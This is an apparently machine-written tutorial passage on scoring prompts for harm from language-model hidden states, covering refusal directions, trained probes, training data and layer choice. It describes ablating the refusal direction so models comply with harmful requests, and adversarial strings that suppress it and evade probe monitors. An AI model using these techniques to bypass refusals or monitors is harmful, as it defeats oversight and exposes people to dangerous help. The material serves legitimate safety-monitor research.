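Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful prompts average (2, 2). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

The difference between the averages is (2, 2), which has length 2.83, so r is (0.707, 0.707). A prompt with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 3×0.707 + 1×0.707 = 2.83, the same as the average harmful prompt. The average harmless prompt scores 0.

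To get the AUROC, start with the spread of the scores. In each group their variance is 0.707²×2² + 0.707²×1² = 2.5. Now pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The gap between their scores is normally distributed with a mean of 2.83 and a variance of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and the AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2.83 / √5) = Φ(1.265) ≈ 0.897

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With SENTINEL's rule, the threshold would be two standard deviations above the harmless mean, or 3.16. The alarm would then catch about 42% of harmful prompts and flag about 2.3% of harmless ones.

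Using only the second number would work better, with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.921. The averages differ by the same amount on both axes, but the first axis is twice as noisy, and difference-in-means ignores noise when it sets r. A trained probe can give the noisier axis less weight.

### What centring and cosine change

Centring means subtracting a fixed vector m from every hidden state before projecting. Since (h − m)·r = h·r − m·r, this lowers every score by the same amount. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, (1, 1), each score in the example drops by 1.41. The average harmful prompt then scores 1.41 and the average harmless prompt −1.41, so the sign shows which average a prompt is closer to along r. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold must also drop by 1.41 to keep its error rates.

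Dividing by the length of h has a larger effect. It turns the projection into the cosine similarity between h and r, which is the score *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses. The table shows both scores for four hidden states, before and after adding (10, 0) to every state. A shift like this could come from something all prompts share, such as the chat template. The shift leaves r unchanged because it moves both averages equally.

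| Hidden state | Projection | Cosine | Projection after shift | Cosine after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the harmful average | 2.83 | 1.00 | 9.90 | 0.81 |
| (3, 1) | 2.83 | 0.89 | 9.90 | 0.76 |
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | 0.71 | 9.90 | 0.71 |
| (0.2, 0.2), close to the harmless average | 0.28 | 1.00 | 7.35 | 0.72 |

Before the shift, a state very close to the harmless average gets the highest possible cosine, because cosine does not depend on the vector's length. After the shift, the same state has a lower cosine than (3, 1). The shift raises every projection by 7.07, so their order stays the same.

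Centring the hidden states can change the order of the prompts when the score is a cosine, but not when it is a projection. Cosine ignores the length of the hidden states, which helps if length varies for reasons unrelated to harm but reduces accuracy if length carries some information about harm. Cosines from two studies are hard to compare unless both studies centred their hidden states in the same way.

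### How Arditi and colleagues choose among candidates

Difference-in-means gives one direction for each combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues considered every layer and every template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidate directions.

They chose among these by changing the model's hidden states and watching how its behaviour changed, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. Each candidate went through three tests:

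- Removal: they subtracted the part of the hidden states that lies along r and measured how inclined the model still was to refuse harmful prompts.
- Addition: they added the difference-in-means vector and measured how inclined the model became to refuse harmless prompts. A candidate passed only if refusal became more likely than not, on average.
- Side effects: they compared the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the removal. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and a candidate had to stay below 0.1.

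They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only make the model output a particular word, such as the "I" in "I cannot". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

These tests select a direction for its influence on behaviour. They don't measure how well the projection separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a developer who wants a detector has to measure the AUROC separately. The selected directions also passed by very different margins. In the addition test, the average log-odds in favour of refusal were 6.85 on Gemma 7B but only 0.126, just above even odds, on Llama-3 70B.

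These tests measure the model's inclination to refuse with what Arditi and colleagues call the refusal metric. Let P be the total probability that the model assigns, for the first token of its answer, to tokens that typically open its refusals. The refusal metric is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). It is 0 when P is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. The metric is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to write a full answer.

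The names are easy to confuse, since the literature uses "refusal score" for two other things.

| Name | Used by | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal metric | Arditi and colleagues | Log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal token | The model's next-token probabilities |
| Refusal score | Arditi and colleagues | 1 if the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", otherwise 0 | The finished text |
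| Refusal score | Chen and colleagues | The projection h·r | A hidden state inside the model |

The first two measures describe the response and the third describes an internal state, so they can disagree. Even the two response measures can mislead about harm. Arditi and colleagues show an answer from an altered Qwen 72B that opens with a refusal and then outlines how to break into a chemical or biological facility. That answer still gets a refusal score of 1.

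### Interventions as tests of meaning

A high AUROC shows that a projection correlates with harm in the test prompts, but not that the model uses the direction. Adding or removing the direction tests this causally. In Arditi's study, removing the chosen directions made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding them made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, notes that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated these effects in English.

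It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues write that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. We can't tell from the yoga answer, because a direction for perceived danger and a direction for declining would both make the model refuse on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

The side effects of removing a direction give some evidence about what else it represents. With the direction removed, most of the 13 models scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. But all 13 scored 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

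Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found another side effect of removing the direction from Llama-3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. The models then rated the mental capacities of chatbots 2.28 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and expressed much more belief in God. Their scores on social and general reasoning tests did not change significantly. More than 99% of the answers were valid both before and after the removal, so fewer refusals cannot explain the change. Kim and colleagues think that safety training taught the models to treat claims about non-human minds as unsafe. If so, a projection onto this direction may respond to talk of animal or machine minds as well as to harmful requests.

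There is also evidence that the refusal direction consistently affects safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a model to change unrelated traits, such as its openness. In five of six models, the cosine between such a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on one simple type of jailbreak. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. Removing the component along the refusal direction from these vectors reduced their effect on jailbreaks, which is better evidence than the correlation alone.

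### Why a direction that detects may not control

A direction can detect, cause or suppress a behaviour without doing the other two. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused comparatively few refusals in two of their three models.

A second invented example shows how this can happen. The harmful training prompts are worded more bluntly than the harmless ones. The first number in the hidden state tracks bluntness, and only the second affects whether the model refuses. The average harmless state is (0, 0), the average harmful state is (4, 1), and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. Difference-in-means gives r = (0.970, 0.243), which points almost entirely along the bluntness axis.

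This direction has an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts like the training set, but only 0.57 on neutrally worded prompts. For example, a harmful prompt in neutral wording, with the state (0, 1), scores 0.24. Adding the full difference, (4, 1), to a harmless state raises the second number, which drives refusal, by 1, and this may be enough to cause a refusal. But removing the part along r from the state (0, 1) leaves (−0.24, 0.94). The second number barely changes, so the model would still refuse.

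The removal test would not reveal the problem if the researcher ran it only on prompts like those in the training set. The average harmful state for those prompts, (4, 1), lies exactly along r, so removing r takes it to (0, 0) and refusal disappears on average. The researcher therefore needs to test both detection and removal on prompts where the suspected coincidence is absent.

Removal can also fail because the model can produce the same behaviour in other ways. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts of each kind per direction. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and others concern requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The researchers then added each direction while three models of 7 to 9 billion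 parameters answered 200 prompts. They chose the prompts so that each model had originally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones.

On Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. Results were mostly the same on the other two models. The clearest exception was on Qwen 7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%.

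Removing single directions worked much less well. The table gives the share of refused prompts that the models stopped refusing.

| Model | Directions from one category | Direction from all 11 categories mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

Most of these directions can cause refusal, but few are necessary for it. A developer who had tested only addition would have concluded that nearly all of them controlled refusal. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. But both results suggest that something besides the safety direction supports refusal.

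A direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily detect harmful requests well either. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and added a machine-optimized string that makes the model comply. The cosine between the final hidden state and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random string of the same length left it high. A score computed from that hidden state would have missed these attacks. The test used one string on one small model, but Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop.

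### Evidence that refusal spans several directions

The 11 directions in Joad's study differed more than they would if refusal had only one direction. Typical cosines between them on Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

The exact cosines are somewhat uncertain. An average over 32 prompts is noisy, which makes two directions look less alike than they are. But most of the directions share the same pool of benign prompts, so anything unusual about that pool affects all of those directions and makes them look more alike.

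The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human led to refusals emphasizing that it is not a person, and adding the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. They found that many categories share a core set of features, while other features are specific to one or a few. This would explain why different directions have similar effects when added, and why a mixed direction works best when removed.

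*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, uses gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make the model steadily more likely to refuse, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without disturbing its answers to harmless ones.

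They then looked for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. In two dimensions, the cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly, though larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

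Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their output from their whole input. The researchers therefore set the stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the cosine between the hidden state and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition. Each additional direction had less effect on its own, but on Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

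A search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that have an effect when someone manipulates them but that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for text that would suppress one of their independent directions. The strings they found suppressed it and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. Text alone can therefore affect that direction, but because these strings were built to do so, the test doesn't show that the model uses it much on normal prompts.

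Another limitation of their method is that all the new directions were optimized to reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction. The search needed examples of refusing and complying answers, and the researchers produced these by manipulating that direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

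The two studies support the conclusion that refusal in these models has a large shared component, which is why a single direction works as well as it does, but also has parts that one direction does not capture. Both studies tested open models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### What a single projection loses

A projection keeps the part of the hidden state that lies along r and discards the rest. In the first worked example, (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0) all score 2.83, so no threshold can separate them. This doesn't matter if the discarded part is unrelated to harm. But if different kinds of harm move the hidden state in different directions, the projection also discards some of the information about harm.

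The size of the loss depends on the angle between the shift and r. When a kind of harm shifts the hidden state along a direction whose cosine with r is 0.6, the score rises by only 60% of the shift's length. Zhao and colleagues found about this similarity on Qwen2 when they compared hate, harassment and violence with other kinds of harm. If the shift is three standard deviations long and the spread is equal in every direction, a score aligned with the shift would have an AUROC of 0.98, a score at a cosine of 0.6 would have 0.90, and a score at a right angle would have 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

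Mixing more kinds of harm into the training prompts brings r closer, on average, to the direction of each kind, but one vector cannot align with several directions at once. If two kinds of harm shift the hidden state by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, projecting onto the direction halfway between them captures 71% of the length of each shift.

A low score may therefore mean that the prompt is harmless, or that it is harmful in a way r doesn't capture. A feature that lowers the projection can also offset one that raises it. This may happen in Llama-3 8B, where Kim and colleagues found that the direction for attributing minds to things pointed partly against the safety direction after instruction tuning, at an angle of 122°.

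Some of what a single score misses may not matter to a developer. A monitor for harmful intent doesn't have to detect that a model will decline a request because it is incomplete. Including such prompts in the training set could make the score less accurate for that purpose, though a monitor meant to predict every kind of refusal does need them. Keeping one projection per direction would preserve more information, but it requires a rule for combining the results. Joad's and Wollschläger's groups both tested the effects of altering the hidden states, so their findings don't establish that a monitor with several projections would catch more harmful prompts.

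## Building the score by training a probe

Unlike difference-in-means, a trained probe can account for noise. The most common kind is logistic regression, which fits one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus an offset, so that harmful training prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

### Logistic regression step by step

The researcher first standardises each number in the hidden state. For the j-th number, this means taking its mean m_j and standard deviation s_j over the training set and computing

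z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

The probe then computes a score and passes it through the sigmoid:

score = w·z + b

p = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training chooses w and b to minimise a loss plus a penalty. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y = 0 for harmless ones, the loss for one prompt is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A harmful prompt with p = 0.9 adds 0.105 to the total, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.303, so confident mistakes raise the total the most. The usual penalty, L2 regularisation, is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets its strength.

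The penalty matters because hidden states are long and training sets are often small. When a training set has fewer examples than the hidden state has numbers, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Scaling up those weights lowers the loss further, so without a penalty they would keep growing until training stopped.

Standardising matters because the penalty discourages large weights. Without standardising, a feature measured on a small scale would need a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would suppress it merely because of its scale.

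Researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by trying several values on held-out data. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried six values of C, from 0.001 to 100, in *Beyond Linear Probes*. C is the setting for penalty strength in the standard Python library scikit-learn, and unlike with λ, a larger C means a weaker penalty. The library multiplies the summed loss by C, so the same C also gives a relatively weaker penalty on a larger training set.

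The score before the sigmoid is the probe's estimate of the log-odds that the prompt is harmful. The sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so it doesn't change the AUROC unless rounding creates ties. One of Oldfield's classifiers gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions a score of 18.11. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in this work, the sigmoid of 18.11 or any higher score rounds to exactly 1. A developer who plans to set a strict threshold should therefore store the score before the sigmoid.

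### What changes on the two-dimensional data

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts averaged (0, 0) and harmful prompts averaged (2, 2), with standard deviations of 2 on the first axis and 1 on the second. For normally distributed data like this, the best linear direction divides each difference between the averages by the variance on that axis:

w = (2/2², 2/1²) = (0.5, 2)

With plenty of data, a weak penalty, and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, logistic regression finds this direction. In the original units, the fitted score is 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 2.5. Three of the hidden states below have the same projection onto the difference-in-means direction, but the fitted score separates them.

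| Hidden state | Projection | Fitted score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the harmful average | 2.83 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (0, 0), the harmless average | 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The averages are now 5 apart, and each group's scores have a variance of 0.5²×2² + 2²×1² = 5. The AUROC is therefore Φ(5/√10), or 0.943, compared with 0.897 for difference-in-means. At a threshold two standard deviations above the harmless average, the detection rate rises from 42% to 59% while the false-positive rate stays at 2.3%.

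As the penalty λ grows, the probe's weights shrink toward zero and their direction approaches the difference in means of the standardised features. In the original units this direction is proportional to (0.4, 1), with an AUROC of 0.939. Without standardisation, a very strong penalty would give the original difference-in-means direction. Standardising alone gives most of the improvement here because the noise on the two axes is independent. When features are correlated, as real ones often are, a fitted probe can gain more.

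### Better prediction, worse intervention

The fitted direction improves detection, but it doesn't describe how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. In the example they differ equally on both axes, and w favours the second axis only because that axis is less noisy. This matters if a researcher uses the direction to change the model's behaviour. Removing the difference-in-means direction from the harmful average, (2, 2), leaves (0, 0), which is the harmless average. Removing the fitted direction instead leaves (1.41, −0.35). Most of the difference on the first axis remains, and later layers could still use it to produce a refusal.

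The mismatch can be greater when features share noise. Suppose harm raises the first number by 2 and has no effect on the second. Both numbers contain the same noise, with a standard deviation of 2, and each also has its own separate noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear score is roughly the first number minus the second, because subtracting cancels the shared noise. This score has an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the first number alone. But adding the score's direction to a hidden state lowers the second number almost as much as it raises the first, which could produce a state unlike any the model normally computes.

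Neither method guarantees a direction that controls behaviour, so a developer who wants to steer the model as well as monitor it should test the direction each method finds by intervening on it.

### Small neural networks and polynomial classifiers

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so it fails when the meaning of one feature depends on another. If harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates them, but the product of the two coordinates, z₁z₂, does. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether detecting deception requires such interactions by comparing logistic regression and a thresholded projection with nonlinear probes.

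One way to model interactions is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), trained on the hidden states. Oldfield's group developed another, the truncated polynomial classifier, which adds higher-order terms to a linear probe:

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the highest degree, and each uₖᵣ is a learned direction. The classifier projects the input onto that direction, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a learned weight λₖᵣ. Squares are enough to produce products of features, since (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂. The researchers used terms up to the fifth degree, with 64 directions per degree. On Gemma 3 27B, this classifier had about 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe.

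The polynomial classifier is trained one degree at a time, starting with an ordinary logistic regression and freezing each set of terms before adding the next. Each shortened version is therefore a working classifier, so the system can stop early. It computes the linear score first and, with an exit threshold τ of 0.1, stops if the probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Otherwise it adds the second-degree terms and checks again, continuing up to the fifth degree. At medium to high values of τ, early exit often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

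Oldfield and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at ICLR 2026. They trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a publicly available safety dataset with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples, many of them adversarial prompts. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the test set, averaged over five training runs. The bilinear probe uses only products of pairs of features.

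| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (base) | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe outperforms the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Llama, the simpler bilinear probe does even better. These figures are averages, and the gains are larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for requests involving private information and for social stereotypes. These two categories had the largest gains among many, and the test set was fairly small, so part of that gain may be due to chance.

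Scores differ much more between validation and test data than between probes. All the linear probes scored above 95 on validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts. On the test set they scored about 10 to 12 points lower, and the polynomials dropped by about as much. On Qwen3, the polynomial's 1.85-point advantage in validation almost disappeared on the test set.

The polynomial probe's extra flexibility helped more on ToxicChat, an outside dataset of user prompts with different labelling rules. The researchers kept the cutoff at a probability of 0.5. The linear Gemma probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial probe caught 82.2% and flagged 8.0%. On another dataset, from OpenAI, both probes flagged about a third of the benign texts.

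These results come from a large training set. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small ones, where they expect flexible probes to need stronger regularisation. McKenzie and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that a linear probe on averaged hidden states performed best with few examples, while probes that learn which tokens to emphasise needed more data to reach their best performance. A linear probe is therefore a sensible default for a few hundred examples, and a nonlinear one is worth trying with tens of thousands, as long as the two are compared on test data from a different source than the training data.

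### Choosing the training examples

The contrast between the positive and negative examples can matter more than their number. The clearest evidence comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed ICML paper on deception detection. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements as its own responses, under a system prompt that told it to be honest or deceptive. They trained 2,000 probes to predict which prompt the model had received, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of about 200 facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The results on Llama-3.3-70B were similar.

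Probes trained on the default pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. The hidden states therefore contained enough information for a linear probe to detect deception, but training on the default examples did not produce a probe that used it well. Switching to a pair of prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, though the researchers picked that pair after seeing its test results. A single pair chosen in advance raised the average AUROC by only 0.032.

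Harm may differ from deception in this respect, but a harm probe can pick up any other difference between its two sets of prompts, as difference-in-means does.

#### Synthetic and real prompts

Synthetic prompts are easy to produce and can cover requests that are rare in real traffic, but the model that writes them may rely on obvious cues. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results depended too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-count classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

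Some of these cues remained. Their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency".

After training the probe on synthetic prompts, the researchers continued training it on real examples from the datasets where they planned to use it. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more, the probe outperformed their best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, starting from the synthetic probe worked better than training on those examples alone. A developer can therefore begin with synthetic prompts and label a small sample of real traffic later.

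#### Benign prompts that sound harmful

A training set also needs harmless prompts that share words and topics with harmful ones, such as the earlier question about killing a process. Without them, a probe can reach a low loss by detecting the topic rather than the harm. For example, Oldfield's nonlinear probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers and another for a love story in which the girl dies, though ToxicChat labels both harmless.

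Oldfield and colleagues consider these flags reasonable and attribute most of the false alarms to different definitions of harm in the two datasets. This may be true, but the flags would still be false alarms for a developer whose own policy allows such requests. A probe learns the labelling policy of its training set, so the developer has to check that this policy matches the product's.

#### Responses from the monitored model or from elsewhere

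A probe that reads or predicts the model's answer needs example responses, unlike a probe for harmful intent. The developer can have the monitored model write them or use existing text from other sources, which researchers call off-policy data. Existing text takes less effort to collect, especially if the model rarely produces harmful answers.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026 preprint) compared these options on seven models that reason in text before answering. The probes had to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. For one version, the researchers ran each model, labelled its answers with an automatic judge, and trained on the hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning. For another, they put text from existing safety datasets into a template with a question about whether the text was harmful, and used the datasets' own labels.

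The gap between the two versions depends on the model and on how the probe combines tokens, though the researchers describe them as nearly equal. When the probe kept the largest value of each learned feature, the template version's AUROC was 0.002 to 0.026 lower on the five Llama and Qwen3 models, but 0.101 and 0.117 lower on the two Gemma 4 models. When the probe averaged instead, the template version was slightly better on one Gemma model, slightly worse on the other, and 0.017 to 0.040 lower on the remaining five. The Gemma estimates have wide error margins. Even so, a developer who trains on outside text should test the probe on the monitored model's own responses before relying on it.

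#### Duplicates across splits

Safety datasets often contain several versions of one request, such as a plain version and the same request inside a jailbreak wrapper. A random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set. The probe can then score well by recognising a request it has already seen. To avoid this, the researcher assigns all versions of a request to the same side of the split. The researcher also needs to search separately for near-duplicates across datasets, because public datasets often contain examples copied from one another.

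The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations used for standardisation from the training data only, and should choose the penalty and the layer using separate validation data. Trying many settings on the test set and reporting the best one inflates the result.

#### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a fraction f of the labels in two equally large classes are flipped at random. The difference between the class averages is multiplied by 1 − 2f, but on average it keeps its direction. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the difference is half as long, and the researcher needs more examples to estimate it well. If an annotator instead labels every rude prompt as harmful, more examples labelled this way will only make the probe more reliable at detecting rudeness.

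Some label errors come from using a dataset for a purpose it wasn't made for. BeaverTails, another training set that Oldfield's group used, labels question-and-answer pairs, so a harmful question with a safe answer can count as safe. That label is wrong for a probe that classifies prompts. Labels from a language model carry a different risk. In McKenzie's study, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the AUROC partly measures agreement with GPT-4o, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels on the samples they checked.

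### Whether sparse-autoencoder features help

Many of the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a hidden state seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe trained on these features could need fewer training examples, and a developer could inspect which concepts it uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Most of the example tasks it describes are unrelated to safety, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences.

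For each task, the researchers selected up to 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The comparison methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw hidden states. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data and then measured it on test data. They did this with and without the sparse-autoencoder probes as candidates. Including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC, and it brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When labels were randomly flipped, logistic regression on the raw hidden states did better on average than the sparse-autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

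Logistic regression on raw hidden states also generalised better when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because the feature responded mainly to the English words.

The features did help the researchers find problems in the data. One feature that seemed to separate human from AI-written text responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Another feature revealed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. An ordinary logistic regression probe led to the same discoveries, but it was considerably less accurate than the grammar feature on the mislabelled sentences.

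Other studies report results more favourable to sparse-autoencoder probes. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken and others at Anthropic found a small advantage on one dataset in 2024, and Gallifant and others found one on safety-related datasets in 2025. Both studies used features from every token. When Kantamneni's group did the same, the share of datasets on which sparse-autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use every token.

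Such features may still be useful for some harm monitors, given the favourable safety results. But they require a second network to run and maintain, so a developer should first show that they beat a well-tuned probe on the raw hidden states of the same tokens.

### What a published probe must state

The standardisation values are easy to leave out, but the weights are meaningless without them. In a study of probes on updated models, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, even test recomputing these values as a repair while keeping the weights fixed. To reproduce a probe, another researcher needs:

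- the target and the source of the labels, including the judge and the generation settings if the labels describe responses;
- the exact model version, its numerical precision, the chat template and the system prompt;
- the layer, the tokens and the rule for combining them;
- the training examples or the full recipe for making them, with the number in each class, the filters and the origin of any responses;
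- the method of splitting the data, including how the researchers handled reworded requests and near-duplicates;
- the mean and standard deviation of each feature, with the data they come from;
- the form of the probe, its weights and offset, the loss, the penalty formula and its strength, the training software and the random seeds;
- the threshold, the prompts used to set it, and whether it applies before or after the sigmoid;
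- the results on each test set with error margins, including the false-positive rate on benign prompts that sound harmful, alongside difference-in-means and a word-count classifier trained on the same data.

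## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the way scores are combined

A developer who trains a probe has to decide which hidden states to use and how to combine them into one score. These choices can matter more than the type of probe. In tests at Google DeepMind on very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A version that took the maximum of a moving average missed 2% but flagged 14% of benign prompts.

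### Why the layer matters

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the same token has a different vector at every depth, and a threshold set at one layer doesn't carry over to another. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits a separate harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1 8B and computes its cosine with the last token's hidden state. For harmful prompts, the cosine stays near zero through about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at 0.4 or more. For benign prompts, it averages about zero at every layer. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be unusually high at layer 5 but unusually low for a harmful prompt at the last layer. Three other models of similar size show the same pattern.

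In the usual account, early layers mostly represent words, middle layers combine them into meaning, and late layers prepare the next token. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026, peer-reviewed at USENIX Security) gives this as a reason to concentrate on the middle layers. But the best depth may also depend on the kind of harm. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) measures harm-related sparse-autoencoder features at four layers of Llama-3.1 8B. Layer 7 responds strongly to requests about drugs and phishing, layer 11 responds most to phishing, and layer 15 responds strongly to drugs, phishing and malware.

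The gain from finding the best layer can still be small. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared probes on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on the best single layer had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.933 for probes on the final layer. The difference was 0.015 on Gemma 2 9B and zero on Llama 8B.

### Choosing without test data

As with the penalty, a developer should choose the layer, the token position and the combining rule on validation data:

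1. Train one probe for each combination of the three.
2. On the validation set, compare detection rates at the false-positive rate planned for the product. Include long prompts and jailbreak wrappers if the product will receive them.
3. Fix the choice and run the test set once.

The highest validation score among the layers overestimates how well the chosen layer works. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each validation estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.94. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but measuring it requires fresh data.

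*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) chooses the layer for its jailbreak detector using a separate calibration set of 125 benign and 125 harmful prompts. From the second half of the layers, it picks the one with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. Kramár and colleagues instead fix the layer in advance, using the one halfway through the model. This avoids the selection problem but may miss a better layer.

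### Combining tokens

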